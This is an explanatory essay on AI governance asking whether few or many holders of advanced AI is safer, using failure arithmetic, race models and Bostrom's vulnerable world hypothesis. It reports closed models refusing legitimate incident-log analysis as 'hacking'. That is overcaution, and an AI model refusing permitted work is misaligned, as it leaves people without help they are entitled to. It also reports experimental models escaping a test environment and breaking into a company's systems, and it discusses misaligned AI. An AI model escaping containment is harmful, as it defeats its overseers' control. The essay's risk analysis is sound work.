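# Centralized versus distributed AI: single points of failure and many sources of failure

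## What it means to concentrate or distribute AI

Advanced AI is concentrated, or centralized, when a few independent organisations hold the most capable systems, and distributed when many do. Which arrangement is safer is a hard question in AI governance, because each additional holder adds both a place where a disaster can start and a party able to correct one.

Suppose only one company can build the strongest models. Banks, ministries and power companies already depend on its newest model, which has a flaw that the company's tests missed. Nobody outside the company has a comparable system to find the flaw, contain the model or take over its work. If someone stole the model, the thief would have a system that only the company could match.

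Now suppose that a hundred organisations hold models of that strength. Ninety-nine test their models, guard them well and screen their customers, but the last one skips its tests, or its owners want to design a pathogen. The precautions at the other ninety-nine do not prevent the resulting harm, though those organisations may help to contain it.

In *AI risk model*, an early blog post, Sotala argued that if one project is far ahead, what matters is whether it succeeds or fails, whereas having many projects raises the chance that at least one project's containment procedures fail, even when nobody is reckless. Sotala also doubted that people could protect themselves by playing rival AIs against each other, since they might be caught in the crossfire. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, treats neither pattern as automatically safe. It also requires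 anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The same requirement applies to predictions of catastrophe from wide access.

### Holders, weights and points of failure

A holder is an organisation or person able to run an advanced AI system and decide how to use it, including by changing or removing its safeguards. Most people who use AI are not holders, because they send requests to a model on the developer's machines and the developer decides which requests to block. This became a problem in July 2026 for Hugging Face, a company that runs a public repository of AI models. Experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and its staff wanted to reconstruct the attack. The leading closed models refused to analyse the logs because their safeguards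 classed the work as hacking. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), the staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

Weights are the numerical values a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without its developer. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download, run and modify, and cannot recall them afterwards.

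Download counts nevertheless overstate how many people can run a model on their own machines. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more specialised chips for serving it, and that even a leaner configuration needs at least eight of the newest ones. Most people who have the file would have to rent machines to run the model.

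In reliability engineering, a single-point failure is one in which a whole system fails because one of its parts does, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary (Electropedia, *single-point failure*, 2015). A single point of failure is the part itself, which nothing else can replace or correct. Engineers usually respond with redundancy, meaning spare parts that can take over.

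Redundancy is less valuable when a single cause can disable several parts that engineers would otherwise treat as independent, a problem that Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) covers. Vibration, contamination or bad maintenance can disable a pump and its backup together. The engineering text *Common cause failures* warns that a classical reliability model may therefore dangerously underestimate risk, and that the shared cause becomes a single point of failure.

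In AI, therefore, the number of organisations may be a poor guide to the number of independent safeguards. If a hundred organisations run adapted copies of the same open-weight model, a flaw in the original may be present in every copy. The World Economic Forum article cites the US corn blight and the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage as warnings against dependence on a few closed developers. Both examples apply equally to dependence on one popular open model.

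### Four things that can be concentrated or spread

People who want to spread AI more widely often mean different things. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits and wider participation in governance, and shows that these aims can conflict. For catastrophic failure, profits matter less, and possession of the weights matters enough to count separately. That leaves four questions to ask of any arrangement: who trains the strongest models, who possesses the weights, who may use the models, and who decides the rules.

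Training is the most concentrated of the four, because it takes the most money and computing power. It can spread geographically and still be concentrated in every other way. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that leading companies will train single models across many sites to get around limits on energy supply, which would reinforce their dominance. Decentralised training, in which many parties contribute their own computers, would bring in new developers. Many people can also collaborate on a single model. Seger and colleagues describe BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand volunteers built over a year with French government funding.

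Possession of AI models can spread widely even when only a few developers train them. In September 2025, 63 percent of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face (existing models that someone had trained further) were based on Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Thousands of people were adapting the work of perhaps a dozen developers. Possession can also spread against the developer's wishes. Meta at first gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it approved, but within about a week the weights were on a public file-sharing network.

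Use is the most widely spread part of AI. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Nearly all of them depend on models that a handful of companies train and run. Many companies could still compete to sell AI even if only one developer trained the models. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note on whether to merge Western efforts to build human-level AI, describes a scenario in which many competing companies adapt and sell a single project's models. The note also identifies a weakness in this design, which is that competition among the sellers would depend on policy, and policy is easier to reverse than the existence of rival developers.

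Distributing authority over the rules can conflict with every other kind of distribution. A public that takes part in decisions about AI may well vote to restrict access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of drug-discovery software that a malicious user could use to find toxins. A few licensed researchers could operate it while everyone benefits from the medicines. Centralizing rule-making also involves a tradeoff. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) counts political power among the advantages of a central body, but its main example also shows a drawback. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that the drafters of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules.

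Suppliers underlie all four. Chinese developers compete with one another, but most want the same Nvidia chips, and many have rented them from data centres elsewhere in Asia. When the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals in 2026, Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, had to delay releases, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. DeepSeek, also Chinese, is trying to move to Huawei chips. Companies that all rented from one cloud provider would be exposed in the same way.

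### Three kinds of failure

"Failure" covers at least three kinds of event. The first is an accident, including loss of control, in which a model does serious harm that nobody intended. The second is deliberate misuse. The third is loss of service, when people who depend on a model can no longer use it. Bengio and colleagues have similar categories for the first two, which they call malfunctions and malicious use. Their remaining category, systemic risk, is broader than loss of service and includes harms such as disruption of the labour market.

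The ordinary engineering case for redundancy applies best to loss of service. If ten suppliers offer comparable models, customers are cut off only when all ten fail together. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 large companies and found that 81 percent were already using or testing three or more families of models (*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned to public access in July 2026 after a temporary suspension (TechRadar, *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*), during which customers with a second supplier could switch. For now such interruptions mostly cost customers money, but they would become dangerous if hospitals or power grids came to rely on a single model.

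With misuse, having more holders raises the risk, because one malicious holder can start an attack however well the others behave. Access to the model's weights matters more here than permission to use the model. A company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests and close a customer's account, whereas someone with the weights can remove the safeguards in private. The textbook AI Safety Book distinguishes bottom-up misuse by members of the public, which open access makes more likely, from top-down misuse by officials and elites, which tight control makes more likely. A sole holder who misuses AI faces no rival with a comparable system.

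The risk of accidents gives reasons both for and against having few developers of frontier models. Each additional developer is another place where an accident can begin. But other developers may notice a fault that the first one missed, or have systems strong enough to contain the damage. These benefits come mainly from training models separately. Distributing more copies of one model adds places where its flaw can do harm, and although more people can then inspect the model, none of them has a differently built one to fall back on.

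### The position in late 2026

A few US developers lead. Late in the year, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with OpenAI and Google in between, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and estimates from 2026 put those models four to nine months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute provided the low end with its estimate of four to seven months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

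By the most widely quoted measure of concentration, three providers account for about 88 percent of US companies' use of language models through APIs, which let a customer's software send requests to a provider's model. The World Economic Forum article repeated this figure in September 2026. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the article, works for Reflection, a developer of open-weight models. The figure supports the article's case for such models, but it did not come from Reflection.

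The original figures come from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and an investor in Anthropic. The report gives Anthropic 40 percent of "usage", OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent, although a footnote explains that these shares approximate dollars spent. In November 2025, the firm surveyed 495 US decision-makers about how they divided their work among models. It then weighted the answers by the size of each application and checked them against public financial information where it could.

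That figure was ten months old when the article appeared, and a newer one suggests still greater concentration. In Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published in November 2026, Anthropic has 55 percent of spending on APIs, OpenAI 31 and Google 9, a combined 95 percent for the same three companies. The market looks less concentrated when measured by the amount of text processed. Open-weight models handle 19 percent of US companies' usage but earn only 4 percent of the spending, largely because they are cheap. *Global Enterprise AI Spending Reaches $176.8 Billion* (Yue, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the same survey, gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. Spending on open models is also concentrated, with 89 percent going to Chinese models and 61 percent to Moonshot's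 Kimi alone.

Other data show a different company in the lead, but still only a few leaders. Wang and colleagues, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending at about 56 percent in January 2026, so each investor's survey put its own company first. Payment records avoid that problem. Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 42.4 percent of customers of the business-payments company Ramp were paying Anthropic and 39.5 percent were paying OpenAI. Only 5.8 percent of the businesses that spend on AI were using platforms that serve many models, including open ones, and nearly all of those businesses were also paying Anthropic or OpenAI.

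All these figures measure dependence, so they are good evidence about loss of service but not about misuse. Someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards may not appear in any provider's sales.

The choice between few and many holders of advanced AI depends on four factors. The first is how many holders there will be, since restricting AI to a few achieves little if rivals, thieves or open releases soon supply a substitute. The second is how often each holder fails in a way that could become catastrophic. This rate may itself change with the number of holders, because competition can make developers hasty and a monopoly can make a developer complacent. The third is whether the failures are stopped or survived, which depends partly on whether advanced AI helps attackers or defenders more. The fourth is whether holders fail at the same time because they share a model, a supplier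 or a mistaken belief about what is safe.

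## How the number of holders changes the odds of catastrophe

Simple arithmetic shows how these four factors combine. Let N be the number of holders, and let p be each holder's yearly chance of a failure that could become catastrophic. Most of the calculations below set p at 1 percent purely for illustration, since nobody has measured p for an AI developer. The comparisons between few and many holders matter more than the totals.

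### When one failure is enough

Suppose that a single failure anywhere causes a catastrophe, as it might if one holder released a pathogen that nobody could contain. Each holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. If holders fail independently, all N of them get through it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the yearly risk of catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each holder independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 percent with one holder, about 3 percent with three, 9.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same logic to a cheap engineered microbe that is prohibitively expensive to defend against. The chance of avoiding its release seems to fall as more independent actors gain access to the technology.

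Risk accumulates over years just as it does across holders. Over 30 years it reaches 26 percent for one holder, 60 percent for three and 95 percent for ten. These totals assume that the danger recurs every year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) support that assumption in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that catastrophe could come at several stages of AI development, including long after the first human-level system. If the danger passes quickly, extra holders add fewer percentage points of risk. Ten holders over three years carry the same 26 percent risk as one holder over thirty.

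Real holders also differ in how careful they are. Suppose nine careful organisations each have a 0.1 percent chance of failure per year and a tenth, careless one has a 10 percent chance. The yearly risk that at least one fails is 10.8 percent, compared with 0.9 percent without the careless holder. Bostrom expects a large enough pool of competitors to contain at least one team willing to build superintelligent AI without adequate safeguards. Having more holders is therefore dangerous partly because it makes a very bad one more likely.

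### When others can stop a failure

So far every failure has been fatal. Let s be the share of failures that somebody stops or that society survives. Each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe falls to p(1 − s), and the yearly risk becomes

1 − (1 − p(1 − s))^N

With ten holders and p at 1 percent, the risk is 4.9 percent if s is 50 percent, about 1 percent if s is 90 percent, and 0.1 percent if s is 99 percent.

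A single holder with nothing to stop its failures has a yearly risk of p. When p is small, the risk from N holders is close to Np(1 − s), where s is the chance that a failure is stopped. Many holders are therefore safer than one unchecked holder only if s exceeds about 1 − 1/N, which is two thirds for three holders, 90 percent for ten and 99 percent for a hundred.

This comparison is too favourable to distribution, because governments and ordinary defences would also stop some of a lone holder's failures. If they stopped half, ten holders would do better only if more than 95 percent of their failures were stopped. The relevant measure is how much protection other holders add to what would exist anyway.

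Going from one holder to two doubles the number of places where a failure can start, so the share of failures that nobody stops must fall by half to keep the risk of catastrophe from rising. Going from nine to ten requires a fall of only a tenth. Suppose that 10 percent of failures cannot be stopped and that each other holder has a 50 percent chance of stopping any of the rest. Compared with one holder, the risk is then 10 percent higher with two holders, 23 percent lower with six, slightly higher with ten, and twice as high with twenty. These inputs are invented, but whenever some failures cannot be stopped, adding holders eventually raises the risk.

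### When every holder must fail

By contrast, adding providers makes a total loss of service less likely, because every provider must fail at once. Suppose a hospital can switch among three AI providers. If each has a 1 percent chance of being down when the hospital needs it, and they fail independently, the chance that all three are down is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Common causes of failure spoil that figure, and reliability engineers often estimate by how much with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides, call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. The model divides each component's failures into two parts. A fraction β (beta) have a common cause that disables every component at once, and the rest affect one component at a time. If p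 now stands for a provider's chance of being down when needed, the chance of losing all three is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)^3

When β is one tenth, the first term is one in a thousand and the second is less than one in a million. Total loss has become a thousand times more likely. Seven more providers would barely help, because they would shrink only the second term.

A tenth is a plausible value for industrial equipment. A checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for final elements such as valves, and an older checklist goes as high as 30 percent for the worst designs. Rausand and Lundteigen list factors that make components fail together, including shared design, software, staff, procedures and location. AI developers share several of these, but how often their models fail together has to be measured.

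The model is crude. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the US nuclear regulator, notes that it ignores causes that disable some components but not others. Nuclear operators have mostly moved to more detailed models, but according to the handbook the beta factor is still useful where data are scarce, as they are for AI. One of the more detailed formulas gives a similar result here. If 90 percent of failure events affect one provider, 5 percent exactly two and 5 percent all three, the chance of total loss is about one in 2,000.

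Common causes of failure have opposite effects on the two kinds of risk. The table shows both risks for three holders, each with a 1 percent chance of failure.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | At least one holder fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 2.8% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 2.0% | about 1 in 200 |
| All | 1.0% | 1 in 100 |

Correlation between holders' failures removes the benefit of backups. But when one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, correlation lowers the risk, because holders that always fail together create only one chance of disaster.

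That reduction is worth less than it looks, since a shared failure also disables the holders who might have contained it. Bostrom raises this against the hope that many AIs, if built from one template, would keep a rogue one in check. Suppose, then, that nobody can stop a shared failure, while other holders stop a share s of the separate ones. The yearly risk is about

βp + N(1 − β)p(1 − s)

Correlation makes many holders behave more like one, so a higher β lowers this sum when many holders are more dangerous than one (s below 1 − 1/N) and raises it when they are safer (s above 1 − 1/N). For example, ten holders who stop 99 percent of one another's separate failures face a yearly risk of 0.1 percent when none of their failures have a common cause, and 0.55 percent when half of them do.

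### How competition changes each holder's risk

All these sums hold p fixed as N changes, though competition may raise it.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Because only the winner can cause a disaster, adding teams changes the risk only by changing how teams behave, not by adding places where a disaster could start.

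In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The harm from cutting safety matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. Adding teams therefore reduces the expected harm but not the gain, so teams choose a safety level of μ/(en), and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams choose full safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

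This result can reverse depending on what the teams know about each other. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, the model's formulas give a 2.1 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety whenever a rival is close behind, and going from two teams to five raises the risk from 8 percent to 19 percent. Today's developers publish benchmark scores for their released models but not for their internal ones, which puts them somewhere between the two cases.

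Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race in more economic detail. Several labs each choose what constant share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance at a commercial prize, but faster research leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

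Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own fraction of the shared danger. The second grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from. The requirement is 0.25 percent a month for a single lab and 8.3 percent for three labs.

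| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Months from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 75 percent risk for three labs is an input to Gan's model. Gan takes it, along with the 18 months and the number of companies, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the example's figures as judgments. Gan also assumes that racing labs use half their computing power for research and that the prize makes up half the industry's value, then picks the κ that makes three labs race at that speed. The model calculates how the risk changes from this starting point as N varies. With a starting risk of 25 percent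 instead of 75, a common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, but the gap is much smaller.

Like the earlier model, this calculation excludes any direct effect of the number of holders. Each of N labs carries 1/N of the industry's hazard, so at any given pace of research the total is the same for two labs as for five, and the rise from 53 to 81 percent comes entirely from faster research. When Gan instead gives each lab a fixed hazard of its own, the incentive to win the prize is strongest with three labs and weakens beyond that, so adding more labs can slow each one down. Total risk still rises with every lab added from one to five.

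In this model, an agreement among the labs lowers the risk far more than reducing their number does. Going from three racing labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a rule that binds all three lowers it by 69 points. If only one lab slows to the agreed pace, the risk falls by 18 points, because its rivals slow only part of the way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms, finds that a higher hazard favours slowing down over racing, and that either can be an equilibrium at intermediate hazard levels.

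Gan and Bostrom disagree about the effects of openness. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish every capability finding slow to the pace of the common rule, because none can get ahead. Bostrom expects openness to make the race closer and prevent a leader from pausing for safety work. They describe different kinds of openness. Gan's result depends on complete and immediate publication, but Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals. Bostrom's competitors share algorithms but can still get ahead by using more computing power or skipping precautions, which is closer to how AI companies operate now.

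Neither *Racing to the precipice* nor Gan's model includes the chance that one developer catches another's mistake or that a monopolist becomes careless, so both leave out ways that more holders could reduce the risk. The earlier break-even can include them. N holders are safer than one when N times their p, times the share of their failures that get through, is less than the lone holder's p times the share of its failures that get through. If competition doubles p, three holders must stop 83 percent of their failures, instead of 67 percent, to match an unchecked lone holder. If monopoly instead makes the lone holder three times as accident-prone as each of the three, they match it without stopping any failures.

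### When backups add danger

Extra holders can raise the risk even when they are not racing. In *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined proposals to station more guards at US nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks, and warned that the extra guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan at length on three reasons why redundancy can backfire.

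One problem with redundancy is that each additional part can bring down the rest. Sagan's example is a jet on which 40 percent of engine failures, such as those that start a fire, destroy the other engines too. Suppose each engine has a 10 percent chance of failing, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple. The chance of losing the aircraft is 10 percent with one engine, 8.2 percent with two, 11.5 percent with three and 15.1 percent with four. The second engine reduces the risk because it can keep the plane in the air if the first fails, but the third mostly adds another source of fire. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave its 777 two engines. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems, which were supposed to back each other up.

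Sagan's other two reasons arise because people, unlike engines, know that they have backups. Guards may be less vigilant if they expect other guards to notice an intruder. Managers may use the extra safety to justify taking more risk. Sagan interprets the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Engineers doubted that a rubber seal would work in the cold, but four senior managers at the contractor dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal. The cold disabled both seals. In other accounts, the cause was pressure to launch on schedule, or rules and habits that had made known defects seem acceptable.

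An AI company might shorten its tests because several other companies will also examine the model, or release a riskier system because rivals have models that could contain it. In both cases the presence of other holders raises p, and any estimate of s that ignores this will make distribution look safer than it is.

It is less clear how often redundancy backfires. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, found that a backup generally reduces the chance of failure, but rejected some managers' belief that it halves that chance, since the parts rarely fail independently. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that an earlier article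 in the same journal had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy. For AI, this literature gives a reason to discount the protection that extra holders provide, but not to assume that they provide none.

### Expected loss and the chance of ruin

Two arrangements can have the same expected loss but very different chances of catastrophe. Suppose a single holder has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, and its failure would destroy everything. Now suppose there are ten independent holders, each with the same chance of failing but able to destroy only a tenth. The expected loss is 1 percent a year in both cases. With ten holders, a partial loss occurs in almost one year out of ten, but the yearly chance of total loss falls from 1 percent to a negligible level, because all ten would have to fail in the same year.

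Even over a century in which nobody repairs any of the damage, the chance of losing everything is 63 percent with the single holder and about 1 percent with the ten, although the expected loss is 63 percent under either arrangement. People who have lost a tenth can rebuild and change their precautions before the next failure, whereas nobody recovers from a total loss. That is a reason to accept more frequent failures, or even a somewhat higher expected loss, to lower the chance of losing everything.

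Dividing control among ten holders makes failures more frequent but total loss less likely, provided that each failure stays within its holder's tenth. A cyberattack on one region's power grid might stay contained, while a contagious pathogen would spread to all ten. If any one failure destroys everything, the ten holders have a 9.6 percent yearly chance of ruin, against 1 percent for a single holder. Even if ordinary failures stay contained, a shared flaw can make all ten holders fail at once. If such flaws cause a tenth of each holder's failures, the chance of losing everything within the century rises from about 1 percent to about 10 percent.

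## The case for few holders

People who want to keep advanced AI in few hands usually start from the possibility that a single failure anywhere could devastate the world. If that is possible, each additional holder adds a chance of disaster that the others may be unable to stop. The best-known argument for taking this possibility seriously is about technology in general and mentions AI only in passing.

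### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

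The main example is Bostrom's alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead discovered that a battery, some metal and some glass were enough to make a bomb. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no private group is known to have had one.

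In Bostrom's thought experiment about easily made nuclear weapons, Szilard could not persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and every explanation would spread the secret. If a government banned nuclear physics, students shut out of the field would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Removing all glass, metal and batteries from the economy would be nearly impossible. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, nihilists, extortionists and people who are merely curious destroy many cities before governments regain control through informants, raids and constant monitoring.

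The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
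- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when they involve states' vital security interests.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is now more than a billion people. As a share of humanity, it is over twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because losses on this scale could justify measures that people would otherwise reject. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is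 false.

### Four types of vulnerability

A type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, will probably devastate civilisation with it. The easier an attack is, the less destructive each one has to be to cause that outcome. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen in that year that would kill billions after a single release, Bostrom would expect civilisation to last only a few years.

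In type 2a, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. During the Cold War, each superpower had missile submarines that the other could not reliably find, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, each side might have attacked for fear that the other was about to.

In Type 2b, a great many actors each have an incentive to do a little damage. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive that ordinary use of fossil fuels would warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius.

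In type 0, people who mean no harm adopt a technology with a hidden danger. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had correctly calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere, but a similar mistake in that calculation could have killed everyone.

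A disaster counts as type 0 only if the people responsible would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination. If they know the risk but accept it because a rival might otherwise succeed first, the vulnerability is type 2a. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligent AI in that category, since the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless one.

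### How many people could start a disaster

In a type-1 world, the outcome depends mainly on how many people have the technology, because only a tiny fraction of them need to be malicious. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At exactly one in a million, the chance that at least one such person has the technology is 1 percent if ten thousand people have it, 63 percent if a million do, and almost 100 percent if ten million do. The threat of punishment would not deter people who accept their own destruction.

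Modest restrictions would achieve little, however. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce type-1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a future technology would let one person devastate the world or would require thousands of separate attackers. That range is so wide that halving the number of attackers would rarely change the outcome. Halving the number of people with access would have the same effect, since it would also halve the expected number of attackers.

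Restriction therefore helps most when it cuts the number of holders by a factor of thousands, as when a company keeps a model on its own machines instead of publishing the weights. Merging three well-guarded companies into two would affect this kind of risk much less. The type-1 argument is therefore a strong reason not to publish dangerous models, but only a weak reason to have a single developer.

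The number of people who can use a technology may also be much larger than the number of holders. Bostrom cites the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote that for much of the Cold War the United States delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons several ranks down the chain of command. During the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point had all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. In an AI company, the people who can use the technology include every employee who can copy the weights or switch off the safeguards.

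Restricting who holds a technology need not deny other people its benefits. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so researchers would not need their own synthesis machines. Selling access to a closed AI model works in much the same way.

### From dangerous inventions to AI

AI could create a type-1 vulnerability by helping people make other weapons. The hard-to-stop microbe in Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness might escape by accident, or someone might release it for blackmail, in war or simply to cause destruction. Even if biology does not favour attackers so heavily, cyberwarfare, drones, molecular nanotechnology or an invention of a superintelligent AI might do so. A world of many independent powers would have to get through all of these technologies without a disaster. Bostrom therefore sees an advantage in having few initial holders, because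 they might find it easier to agree on common controls.

AI could also be the dangerous invention itself. *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a 2020 post from AI Impacts, considers what would happen if individuals gained far more computing power and unsafe human-level AI were much easier to build than safe AI. The world could then become vulnerable quite suddenly. Careless or overconfident builders would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and they are surely more common than people who want to destroy civilisation.

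*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) turns the argument into a policy of nonproliferation. The three are an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. They would let a dual-use technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, and limit it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attackers but the harm would stay local, they consider the right policy debatable. They would restrict AI that can help make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, which assumes that attackers have the advantage in those fields.

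Hendrycks and colleagues fear that an AI system could guide a group like Aum Shinrikyo through designing a pathogen, obtaining the materials and spreading it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members had limited expertise, released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000.

To keep such capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states, they would have governments license sales of advanced chips, inspect the places where the chips are supposed to be, and require firmware that can detect when a chip has crossed a border. Developers would guard their weights against theft and build safeguards that detect and block malicious use. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would leave only the chip controls in place, since no one would need to steal the weights and users could remove the safeguards.

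Hendrycks and colleagues oppose having a single holder. They reject proposals for a US "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, because rivals could easily see the site by satellite and would not wait for the project to succeed. Their "Multipolar Strategy" would leave several great powers with advanced AI while denying its most dangerous uses to anyone who might behave like Aum Shinrikyo.

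### Each project as a draw from the urn

In an online reply to Forethought's note on merging Western AI projects, one reader applied the urn analogy to AIs instead of inventions. Each project that builds a human-level AI draws a ball, and that AI may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. As with independent holders in general, more projects mean a higher chance that at least one AI is misaligned. Competition could raise the risk further by encouraging hasty work, but the risk would grow with the number of projects even without it.

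The extra chances of building a misaligned AI matter only if such an AI could do harm that aligned ones can't prevent. The reader believed it could, because people are easy to kill and threaten, so attackers would beat equally well-equipped defenders. Having an aligned AI three months before someone else built a misaligned one would not help much. It would be safer to have one careful project that inspects each new AI, uses the good ones for safety research, and builds another only when that research has improved the odds that it will be aligned.

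The same reasoning applies to theft. As an invented example, suppose thieves have a 50 percent chance of stealing one project's model. If there were three projects, the thieves might have to divide their efforts, and their chance against each might fall to 33 percent. Their chance of stealing at least one model would still rise to 70 percent. However, a single large project might attract more determined thieves.

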